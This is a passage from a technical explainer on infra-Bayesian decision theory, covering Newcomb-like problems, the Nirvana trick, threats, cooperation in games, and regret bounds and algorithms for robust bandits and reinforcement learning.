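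Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring too early may settle on one box, but only because it hasn't learned that taking both pays more.

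Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random experiments, never gives both cities equal probability, so it cannot converge. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, learners whose choice probabilities changed gradually with the estimated values did converge in simulations, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough.

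These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts each action with a fixed accuracy *a*, and the learner cannot randomise unpredictably, the task becomes an ordinary learning problem. The learner observes average rewards of 10*a* for taking one box and 11 − 10*a* for taking both, and learns to take one box when *a* is above 0.55. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while somebody who knows its source code can predict the probability of each action.

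A learner that converges can still do well against a direct opponent. In a zero-sum game against a counterpart that sees the learner's policy and best-responds to it, only maximin strategies can be ratifiable. Newcomb's problem is harder for these learners because the predictor rewards a policy that they would never choose by comparing individual actions.

### The Nirvana trick

Infra-Bayesianism represents a policy-dependent environment as a set of ordinary environments, each with one possible prediction built in. For Newcomb's problem, the set has two environments, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty.

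Applying maximin to this set gives the wrong answer. In the worst case, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1, so the agent takes both. This happens because the set allows combinations that an accurate predictor rules out, such as an agent taking one box and finding it empty.

Diffractor and Kosoy remove these combinations with what they call the Nirvana trick. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction built into the environment, the agent receives the best possible reward, or an infinite one. Murphy, the imagined adversary, then has no reason to pick an environment whose prediction the agent would contradict.

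| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes one box. Kosoy explained to Filan that such an imaginary reward is consistent with everything the agent will observe, because a perfect predictor never makes a mistake that the agent could see.

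This construction also works if the predictor is imperfect. With probability *a*, each environment fills the opaque box or leaves it empty as its built-in prediction requires, and otherwise it does the opposite. Taking one box is worth 10*a* and taking both is worth 11 − 10*a*, as before. If the designer knows only that the accuracy lies between *l* and *h*, the worst-case values are 10*l* for one box and 11 − 10*h* for both, so the agent takes one box when *l* + *h* is above 1.1. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, these values are 5 and 2, and the agent takes one box. If the designer has no information about accuracy, they are 0 and 1, and the agent takes both. The agent's choice therefore depends on evidence that the predictor is good, and a fraudulent predictor that convinced the designer it was accurate could leave the agent with an empty box.

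The size of the imaginary reward matters when the agent is unlikely to expose a false prediction. Suppose a false prediction lowers the agent's reward by 5 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 the agent contradicts it and reaches Nirvana. Murphy gains from using the false prediction unless Nirvana is worth at least 495 more to the agent than the ordinary outcome. An infinite reward always deters Murphy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a follow-up by Appel and Kosoy, uses an infinite reward for that reason, though the mathematics is neater if Nirvana instead gives the highest ordinary reward at every later step.

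Infinite rewards also create a problem. An agent that chose its boxes by tossing a coin would contradict any definite prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Its policy would appear perfect only because of a flaw in the model. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies.

### Treating a contradiction as missing probability

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces Nirvana with a rule about probabilities. The agent minimises its greatest expected loss, where losses run from 0 to 1. The probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of a logical contradiction. When the agent's action contradicts the built-in prediction, that branch of the environment gets probability zero and adds nothing to the expected loss.

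In Newcomb's problem, suppose that getting 10 is a loss of 0 and getting 1 is a loss of 1. If the agent takes both boxes, its loss is 1 in the environment where the predictor expected this, and no probability remains in the other environment, so its greatest expected loss is 1. If it takes one box, its loss is 0 in both environments. The agent therefore prefers to take one box.

Wyeth and Hutter also used probabilities that sum to less than 1, but they assigned the missing probability to the worst outcome. Gelb's rule in effect assigns it to the best outcome, because a contradictory branch cannot happen and should not count against a policy. Kosoy gave Filan a related justification for the original trick. A hypothesis can represent an impossible event as an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

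### A blackmail letter and a coin toss

One-boxing alone would not distinguish this method from evidential decision theory. Gelb also applies it to XOR blackmail, in which an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. It sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

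- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

An agent that pays receives the letter whenever there are no termites, so its expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that refuses receives the letter only when there are termites, and its expected cost is $10,000. Refusing is better, but evidential decision theory recommends paying because an agent that pays after receiving the letter can infer that it has no termites.

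Under Gelb's method, the worst environment for an agent that pays is the one that predicts payment, where the expected cost is $10,990. In the environment that predicts refusal, this agent pays nothing when there are no termites, and the branch with termites adds nothing to the expected cost because the agent contradicts the prediction. An agent that refuses has an expected cost of $10,000 in both environments. In the one that predicts payment, the 99% of cases with a letter add nothing because refusing contradicts the prediction, but the 1% with termites still count. The agent therefore refuses, since refusing has the lower worst-case expected cost.

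In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, an agent that considers only what can still happen has no reason to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because its update stores the value of the tails branch, as it did for the yellow balls in the urn.

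| Problem | Best policy | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | refuse | pay |

A Bayesian could also get all three right by using updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy with the highest expected utility before any observations and keeps to it. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why that was not enough, and the main answer was realizability. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that, with infinite rewards for contradictions and some further machinery, infra-Bayesianism reproduces updateless decision theory in a single policy-dependent environment and yields a maximin version of the theory for a suitable set of such environments. The post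 admits that analysing the puzzles this way is cheating in a sense, because it gives the agent the right hypothesis at the start.

### Pseudocausality

The basic method can fail if an agent's policy keeps it from reaching the situation in which it would contradict a false prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box when it sees that the box is full. A policy must then specify what the agent does if the second box is empty and if it is full.

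| If empty | If full | True value | Worst-case value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | 10 | 0 |
| takes one | takes both | 0 | 0 |
| takes both | takes one | 10 | 1 |
| takes both | takes both | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent would take one box if it saw that the box was full, so an accurate predictor fills it and the agent gets 10. But Murphy can pick the environment that predicts "takes both" whether the agent sees a full box or an empty one. In that environment the box is empty and the agent takes both as predicted, so it never sees the full box that would let it prove the prediction wrong. Both of the last two policies therefore have a value of 1 in the model, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one that would earn 10 with an accurate predictor.

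Pseudocausality rules out problems of this kind. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible outcomes are all compatible with π* is also optimal. An outcome is compatible with π* if π* would have taken the same actions after the same observations. The transparent problem fails this condition. If π* is the policy in the third row, the policy in the last row is a counterexample. It always leads to an empty box, after which the agent takes both boxes, as π* would, but it is worth 9 less than π*. If π* is the policy in the first row, the policy in the second row is a counterexample.

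The problem becomes pseudocausal with a small change, in which the predictor instead leaves the box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An empty box would contradict the prediction, so the agent always finds a full box and gets 11, which is the policy's value in both the model and the true problem.

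*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* generalizes from such cases. The method works when an agent has to be willing to make a bad situation worse so that it never arises, as with the empty box, but can fail when the agent has to be willing to give up something in a good situation so that it can arise, as with the full box.

Gelb states a theorem about agents that face the same pseudocausal problem repeatedly. As the agent gives more weight to the future, its best loss in the model approaches the best loss in the true problem, and policies that do well in the model also do well in the true problem.

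Occasional mistakes by the predictor can repair the transparent case. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. An agent that would take only the full box then has some chance of contradicting that false prediction. If Murphy uses the prediction in every round, only (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> of the probability remains after *n* rounds. With ε = 0.05, less than 1% remains after 100 rounds, so the false prediction can then do little harm to the agent's average. This takes many rounds in Gelb's formulation, whereas an infinite Nirvana reward deters Murphy in the first round.

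A designer can also add the noise to the agent by making it occasionally take an action it did not intend. Kosoy told Filan that this works with a small loss but seemed a little hacky. She also suggested that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness, since it excludes environments that punish an agent for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. However, a capable adversary might not meet that standard.

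### Threats

Suppose a counterpart demands 10 from the agent and threatens it with a loss of 100 if it refuses. The worst-case value of a policy of paying or refusing depends on how the counterparts in the agent's set respond to that policy.

If the set contains only an accurate predictor that threatens agents it expects to pay, refusing is best. Paying has a value of −10. If the agent refuses, the environment where the predictor expects payment leads to a contradiction, and the environment where it expects refusal contains no threat, so refusing has a value of 0. The reasoning has the same form as in the empty-box case. Because the agent would accept a worse result if threatened, the predictor does not threaten it.

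The calculation changes if the set also contains a counterpart that threatens everyone and punishes anyone who refuses, whatever it predicted. Refusing is then worth −100, so the agent pays. If the set also allows a counterpart that takes the payment and causes the damage anyway, paying falls to −110 and the agent goes back to refusing.

| Counterparts in the set | Worst case if it pays | Worst case if it refuses | Maximin choice |
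|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens only those it expects to pay | −10 | 0 | refuse |
| Also one that punishes everyone who refuses | −10 | −100 | pay |
| Also one that punishes everyone | −110 | −100 | refuse |

Widening the set therefore has no consistent effect on how willing the agent is to give in. An agent is vulnerable if its designer allows for the possibility that the counterpart always carries out its threats, but trusts the counterpart to keep its promises. Such an agent will pay any demand below 100, so a counterpart that knows the agent's rule can demand 99. This works even if the counterpart does not intend to carry out the threat, as long as the designer cannot rule out that it would.

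A bound on probabilities offers some protection against threats. Let *h* be the highest probability the set allows for a counterpart that punishes every refusal, and suppose every other counterpart threatens only agents it expects to pay. Refusing is worth −100*h* and paying is worth −10, so the agent refuses if *h* is below 0.1. If the demand is only 1, the agent refuses only if *h* is below 0.01. Small demands are harder to resist, and the counterpart can repeat them. An agent that judges each demand separately may pay a demand of 10 eleven times, losing 110 to avoid a loss of 100. If the counterpart can cause the damage only once, an agent that evaluates whole policies can foresee the total and refuse from the start.

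Refusing also requires the agent to keep to its policy when threatened. It can then infer that the counterpart is not the kind that predicts accurately and leaves refusers alone, and by paying it would lose 10 instead of 100. An agent that chooses again based only on this evidence will pay, and a predictor that foresees this will threaten it. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent keeps refusing and accepts the loss of 100 if it has met a counterpart that punishes regardless. A designer who cannot tolerate that loss has to limit the damage the counterpart can do, because refusing does not rule out the loss.

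### Games in which both sides could gain

The table gives the agent's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The counterpart's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Agent's action | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Cooperating has a worst-case value of 0 and defecting has a worst-case value of 1, so two maximin agents defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In a single round, causal decision theory leads to the same result, because defecting yields more whatever the other player does.

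The drawback of worst-case play is clearer when the game repeats. Suppose two agents play ten rounds. An agent that always defects is guaranteed at least 10 units of reward. Tit for tat, which begins by cooperating, guarantees only 9, because a counterpart that always defects exploits the first round. If nothing constrains the counterpart's strategy, a maximin agent therefore rejects tit for tat. But two agents that play tit for tat get 30 each, while two that always defect get 10 each, so each defector gives up 20 units to raise its guaranteed minimum by 1.

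Modest evidence about the counterpart is enough to change this choice. Suppose the counterpart plays tit for tat with probability at least *q* and may do anything otherwise. Tit for tat then has a worst-case value of 30*q* + 9(1 − *q*). Always defecting earns 14 against tit for tat, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Its worst-case value is therefore 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*). Tit for tat is better if *q* is above 1/17, or about 0.06. A designer could also set the required floor at 9 instead of the highest possible value, which would let the agent try tit for tat.

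Prediction can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. If the counterpart cooperates exactly when it predicts that the agent will, the game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. With the Nirvana trick, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates. If the set also allows a probability of up to *h* that the counterpart always defects, cooperating is worth 3(1 − *h*) and defecting still 1, so the agent cooperates when *h* is below two-thirds.

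Value-based learners do worse here. Bell and colleagues note that when a player in a symmetric game faces an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. A value-based learner playing against a copy of itself can therefore converge only to defection, although it would earn three times as much if both cooperated.

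Infra-Bayesian results on games were still limited when Kosoy spoke to Filan in 2021. She thought optimal play in zero-sum games followed easily from the worst-case rule. For other games, she expected to be able to prove that infra-Bayesian agents learn to play only rationalizable strategies, which are best responses to some belief about opponents who also choose sensibly. An agent would then be guaranteed the highest worst-case value against such opponents, which can exceed its worst-case value against arbitrary ones.

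Such a guarantee would not by itself produce cooperation. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the only rationalizable strategy, so the guaranteed payoff remains 1. In the joint project described earlier, contributing and holding back are both rationalizable, so an agent that plans for the counterpart's worse choice still holds back.

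## Learning from experience without losing the floor

If the agents in the joint project met many times, experience could narrow the range of probabilities that makes them both hold back. But as the contractor's honest jobs showed, an agent can't treat a counterpart's past behaviour as a sample from a fixed distribution. It can instead start with several credal sets as hypotheses and learn which ones the counterpart's behaviour stays within.

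### The robust bandit, round by round

A bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit or slot machine, is a repeated choice in which an agent learns about an action only by taking it. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced the robust version. Before the first round, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each action. The learner knows what reward each action and outcome would bring, but not which hypothesis is true. Each round then has four steps:

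1. The learner picks an action.
2. The adversary sees the action and picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to it.
3. An outcome occurs with the probabilities the adversary picked, and the learner observes it.
4. The learner receives the reward for that action and outcome.

The adversary may take the whole history into account and pick a different distribution every time. Over *T* rounds,

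regret = *T* × *V* − expected total reward,

where *V* is the highest worst-case value of any action under the true hypothesis. This value is the floor, the most that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee itself per round.

A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. Regret of √*T* averages 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million. Regret of *T*<sup>2/3</sup> averages 0.01 per round over a million rounds.

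Because the adversary moves second, tossing a coin to choose between two actions doesn't raise the floor, just as it didn't help against a counterpart that foresees the result. If the counterpart can't foresee the result, the designer can define each action as a set of odds, such as a probability of showing heads in matching pennies. Kosoy represents zero-sum games this way.

### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

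Suppose action A pays between 0.3 and 0.9, with the adversary choosing the amount, and action B always pays 0.5. The worst case is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the floor is 0.5.

| What A pays | Total from A in 1,000 rounds | Total from B | B's regret in hindsight | B's regret against the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.9 | 900 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| always 0.3 | 300 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that always plays B has no regret against the floor, even if A would have earned 0.9 every time. Most work on adversarial bandits uses a stricter benchmark, the total that the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Every action would have earned at least its worst-case value in every round, so this total is never below the floor. A learner with low hindsight regret therefore has low regret against the floor.

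Such learners exist when the number of actions, *K*, is small. Exp3, a standard algorithm, shifts probability towards actions that have earned high rewards, and its hindsight regret is about √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors. The stricter benchmark becomes unattainable when each choice is a whole policy for a long interaction. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem of Tian and colleagues showing that, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

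Suppose an episode works like a combination lock. It has 20 steps with two actions at each, and the counterpart gives a reward of 1 at the end only if the agent has followed a secret sequence. The best policy in hindsight earns 1 in every episode, but the agent has to find it among 2<sup>20</sup> sequences, or about a million, and each extra step doubles that number. If the counterpart is free to withhold the reward altogether, the floor is 0 and the agent has no regret against it. This weaker benchmark makes the problem solvable because the agent doesn't have to find the sequence.

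Hindsight regret has another weakness against a counterpart that reacts, because it holds the counterpart's moves fixed. In ten rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, always defecting earns 14 and always cooperating earns 30. But tit for tat responds to constant defection with one cooperation and nine defections, and constant cooperation would have earned only 3 against those same moves. An agent that always defects therefore has no hindsight regret, although it could have earned more than twice as much by always cooperating. It also has no regret against the floor of 1 per round, so replacing the hindsight benchmark with the floor does not by itself solve the problem.

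### Adding hypotheses

The designer can require more of the learner by adding hypotheses. Suppose the class also contains the hypothesis "A pays at least 0.8", whose floor is 0.8. If A always pays 0.9, both hypotheses about A are true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in the class must come close to the highest floor among the true ones. A learner that plays B for 1,000 rounds now has a regret of 300.

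The adversary may still give a reward of 0.9 for a long time and then switch to 0.3. If rewards are exact, the learner can play A until its reward falls below 0.8, and then play B forever. If A's reward never falls below 0.8, the learner has no regret. If it does, only the original hypothesis is true and the floor is 0.5, so the learner loses at most 0.2 relative to the floor, in the round when the adversary switches. The adversary gains nothing by waiting longer. This argument holds only if one bad round does limited damage, so it does not apply to traps, where later actions cannot repair the damage.

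Noise makes the switch harder to detect. Suppose A gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the adversary controls only the probability of a 1. A single 0 is then weak evidence of a switch. Over *n* rounds, chance alone moves the average reward by about 1/√*n*, so the adversary can hide a total loss of about √*n* in the noise. This is the basic reason regret in these problems usually grows at least as fast as √*T*.

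Adding hypotheses can also give the agent a reason to cooperate. Appel and Kosoy allow an action to be a policy for a whole episode, so the designer can treat ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as one round of a robust bandit. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that, in each episode, the counterpart cooperates as long as the agent has. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the counterpart does after the agent defects. The best policy under it is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, earning 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. If the hypothesis is true, a low-regret learner must approach 32 per episode, and constant defection no longer meets this benchmark.

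However, a richer class of hypotheses can be much harder to learn. Kosoy warns that hypotheses of the form "the expected reward is at least this much" often lead to poor regret bounds. Exp3 avoids this problem when there are two actions, but the problem is more serious when the actions are the points on a sphere in *D* dimensions and each hypothesis limits the average outcome to one side of a plane. For a family of problems that approaches this case, Kosoy proves that regret must grow roughly as *T* raised to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1), which is 0.9 in 21 dimensions.

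In these problems, the adversary can respond to any action that is not very close to the best one with an outcome slightly below the floor. The agent then learns only that the best action is elsewhere, and in many dimensions this leaves a very large number of regions to search.

### Learning sets defined by equations

To avoid this difficulty, Kosoy studies hypotheses that restrict only the expected outcome, fixing some of its features exactly and leaving the rest free. The restrictions are linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters.

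In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. People in a residential district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are unknown constants. But the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights, so the hypothesis does not specify it. The reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights.

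The learner has to estimate two constants, but it never has to predict how leisure traffic splits between the two routes. In the worst case, all of that traffic takes the route with the longer wait. The best timing therefore treats the two crossings alike, and the learner uses experience to decide how to divide the time between leisure traffic and the third road. An ordinary bandit algorithm would assume that each timing has a fixed average reward. An algorithm for linear adversarial bandits would assume that each day's reward is a linear function of the timing, which fails if drivers abruptly change routes when a red light becomes too long.

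Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. It selects the one with the highest floor and repeats the best action under that hypothesis until the average outcome is enough to narrow the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that conflict with that average and starts again. Choosing the most favourable hypothesis is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent obtains the high floor if that hypothesis is right, and it learns something if the rewards are disappointing.

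Kosoy proves that this algorithm's regret grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The bound also grows with the square of the number of parameters and with 1/*S*, where *S* measures how cleanly the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes.

A circle of radius 1 shows why *S* matters. Suppose average outcomes lie inside the circle, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and a hypothesis fixes the vertical coordinate at *h*. The worst outcome is the left end of the horizontal chord at height *h*, with reward −√(1 − *h*²). Changing *h* from 0 to 0.01 moves this reward from −1 to −0.99995. Changing *h* from 0.99 to 1, where the horizontal line only touches the circle, moves it from −0.14 to 0. Near the tangent, a small error about the hypothesis causes a large error about the floor. Kosoy also proves a lower bound showing that some dependence on *S* is unavoidable.

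Regret grows much more slowly, as the logarithm of *T*, if under every hypothesis even the highest expected reward of an inferior action is below the floor by at least a fixed amount *g*. The bound also includes a factor of 1/*g*, so it is weaker when *g* is small. If A's reward were between 0.1 and 0.4 and B's were 0.5, the condition would hold with *g* = 0.1. It fails in the original example, where A's reward can be 0.9. A counterpart that can make a poor action look good for a while can therefore prevent the learner from achieving this slower growth in regret.

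### An ellipsoid of outcomes

Kosoy's thesis doesn't examine the algorithm's running time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds. The paper assumes that actions and outcomes both lie in balls and that the reward is linear in each.

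Their learner keeps a record of what the adversary has already done. It combines each action and its average outcome into one point. Under the true hypothesis, the points that can occur satisfy a set of linear equations, so they all lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. The learner does not know this surface, but it can enclose the points it has seen in an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. The simpler version works as follows:

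1. Start with a small ellipsoid and divide the *T* rounds into blocks of *n* rounds.
2. At the start of a block, look for an action that has no outcome inside the ellipsoid. If there is one, play it.
3. Otherwise, find the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid for each action, and play the action whose worst outcome gives the highest reward.
4. Repeat the action throughout the block and average the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√*n*.
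5. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, leave the ellipsoid unchanged.

The learner in effect assumes that the adversary can do only what the learner has seen it do. Apart from noise, this makes each action look at least as good as it really is. Options the adversary never uses do no harm, so the learner does not need to discover them.

If the average outcome of a block falls inside the ellipsoid, the average reward is at least as high as the learner expected. It is therefore at most about 1/√*n* below the floor, and the total shortfall over the block is at most about √*n*. If the average outcome falls outside, the shortfall can reach about *n*, but the learner then enlarges its ellipsoid. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, and the size of the balls limits how far the ellipsoid can grow, so the number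 of enlargements grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

There are at most *T*/*n* blocks of the first kind, so the total regret is about *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the two terms compare as follows.

| Block length *n* | Cost of blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid | Cost of the other blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
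| 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 |

Short blocks leave too much noise in the averages, while long blocks spend too many rounds on actions that turn out badly. These two sources of regret balance when *n* = *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, so regret grows as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

The omitted constants are large. With two-dimensional actions and outcomes and blocks of 10,000 rounds, the proof allows up to 153 enlargements, but a million rounds contain only 100 such blocks, so the proof does not rule out every block going badly. The rate describes much longer runs, and even then a regret bound limits the total loss but does not prevent individual bad rounds.

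### From *T*<sup>2/3</sup> to the square root of *T*

The fixed block length is wasteful because the learner finishes a block even when the first few outcomes are plainly outside the ellipsoid. Kosoy and Pathak's faster learner ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also considers every possible outcome and adds a bonus to the reward that increases with the outcome's distance from what it has seen.

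Let *p* be the squared distance of an action and outcome from the centre of the ellipsoid, measured in units of the ellipsoid's own width in that direction. The score of an action is

min over outcomes of (reward + λ*p*),

where λ is a constant that the designer sets. The bonus λ*p* makes unfamiliar bad outcomes count for less in the minimum, so the learner remains optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. It plays the action with the highest score and recalculates *p* for the average outcome after every round. When the number of rounds in the block times *p* reaches 1, it ends the block and enlarges the ellipsoid, giving longer blocks more weight. If *p* stays near 0.5, the block lasts two rounds. If *p* stays near 0.0001, it lasts about 10,000.

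The reward lost in a block, compared with the floor, is now at most about λ, plus 1/λ for each round in the block, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of blocks grows as the logarithm of *T*, so the total regret is at most about λ + *T*/λ. Setting λ = √*T* makes the two terms equal. For a million rounds, each term is then about 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the simpler learner.

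No learner can improve on √*T* by more than logarithmic factors. If the hypothesis leaves the adversary no choice about the average reward, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit, for which researchers had already proved a lower bound of √*T*.

Kosoy and Pathak disclose substantial help from AI in their preprint. They proved the slower rate and the hardness results mostly themselves. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their accumulated notes, improved the bound to √*T*. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs over many rounds of feedback. If the proof of the faster bound turned out to be wrong, Kosoy's earlier theorem would still establish the √*T* rate for a learner with no limit on computing time. The simpler learner would still achieve the slower rate in polynomial time, if its own appendix proof is sound.

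### When is a class of hypotheses learnable?

The ellipsoid relies on linear equations, so other classes need a different method. Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner may have to accept while its observations cannot distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Foster and colleagues had introduced the coefficient for ordinary hypotheses, which give a single distribution for each action.

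Suppose the learner currently believes that A pays 0.9 and B pays 0.5. The hypotheses "A pays 0.3 to 0.9" and "A pays at least 0.8" both fit this belief, and further payments of 0.9 will not tell them apart. The floor is 0.5 under the first hypothesis, from playing B, and 0.8 under the second, from playing A. The learner plays A because it is expected to earn 0.9, which is above both floors, while B would fall 0.3 short of the second. If another hypothesis gave a high floor to an action the learner had rarely tried, the learner would have to play that action with enough probability to test it.

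The learner considers every way of dividing probability among its actions. For each one, it finds the largest regret among the hypotheses that it could not easily distinguish from its current belief using its observations. It chooses the division that makes this regret smallest, and the coefficient is the regret that remains. A low coefficient means that actions that would lead to high regret also produce useful evidence.

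Appel and Kosoy had to change how they measured the distance between a belief and a hypothesis. A wide hypothesis can include every distribution in a narrow belief, but not the reverse. The belief that A pays exactly 0.9 is at distance 0 from the hypothesis that A pays 0.3 to 0.9, because the adversary is free to pay 0.9 every time. But a belief that allows payments of 0.3 is far from the hypothesis that A always pays 0.9. The distance is therefore the largest gap between any distribution in the belief and the nearest one in the hypothesis.

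They also replaced a sharp limit on distance with a gradual one. Under the original definition, a hypothesis just beyond the limit did not count. Under the new one, a hypothesis whose squared distance is twice the limit can still count with half its regret. They needed this change because they could not extend the earlier algorithm's guarantees to hypotheses beyond the limit.

In each round, the resulting algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, forms a belief about the outcome of each action, then draws one from the probability distribution that minimises the coefficient. Its regret depends on the coefficient, on how far its beliefs are from the true hypothesis, and on how much they overestimate the rewards the agent receives. With ordinary hypotheses, a belief close to the true one also avoids overestimating rewards, but this fails when hypotheses are sets. If the true hypothesis is that action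 A gives a reward between 0.3 and 0.9, a belief that A gives 0.9 is within that hypothesis even while A is giving 0.3.

Averaging past outcomes does not remove the second error. Suppose A alternates between payments of 0.9 and 0.3 in blocks that double in length, like the coin on which Laplace's rule failed. A learner that keeps playing A and predicts the average of its past payments will overestimate throughout each low block. By the end of a long low block, its overestimates exceed its underestimates by a total of about 9% of the number of rounds so far. Appel and Kosoy instead use an estimator that imitates a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts.

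The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes a learner can learn with regret below *T* raised to some power less than one. In this sense, the coefficient separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones, though it ignores the time needed to compute the actions.

### Bounds for linear bandits and reinforcement learning

For robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy keep the √*T* rate of the 2024 thesis but reduce the dependence on the number of parameters, *Z*, from *Z*² to *Z*. Kosoy's lower bounds show that the dependence cannot be better than linear in general.

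They also study tabular reinforcement learning, where the agent can list all the states and actions. An agent that knew the set of possible transitions for each state and action could plan with the robust Bellman equation, but here it has to learn those sets from experience. With *S* now standing for the number of states, *A* for the number of actions, *H* for the number of steps in an episode and *T* for the number of episodes, they prove a regret bound of

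*H*√(*S*³*AT*),

apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound of Tian and colleagues was *H*²(*SAT*²)<sup>1/3</sup>. For ten states, five actions and ten steps, a million episodes give an average shortfall per episode of about 0.7 under the new bound and 3.7 under the earlier one, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The new bound is better only when *T* exceeds about *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶, which is 50 episodes in the example but 500 million with 100 states. It has a better rate in *T* but depends more heavily on the number of states, which is often the larger difficulty in practice.

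The algorithm behind the new bound is not computationally efficient. When Appel and Kosoy wrote, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a √*T* rate with a factor that grows only polynomially in the numbers of steps, states and actions. A related algorithm for zero-sum games runs in polynomial time, but it requires the agent to observe its opponent's actions. In a robust decision process, the agent normally sees only the resulting state, not the distribution the adversary picked.

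### Which problems a learner can solve in time

The ellipsoid learner has to find the action with the highest score, where each score is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite that minimum as a maximum over an auxiliary vector, so the learner can search for the action and the vector in a single maximisation. Problems of this form are hard in general, but this one has only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the actions and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock published a method in 2016 that solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

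Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. In the table, a simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in higher dimensions, and a polytope is any bounded shape with flat sides.

| Set of actions | Set of outcomes | Equations | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | the action only shifts the constants | polynomial time |
| simplex | ball | same | polynomial time |
| ball | simplex | same | NP-hard |
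| polytope | ball | same | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | the action also changes the coefficients of the outcome | NP-hard |

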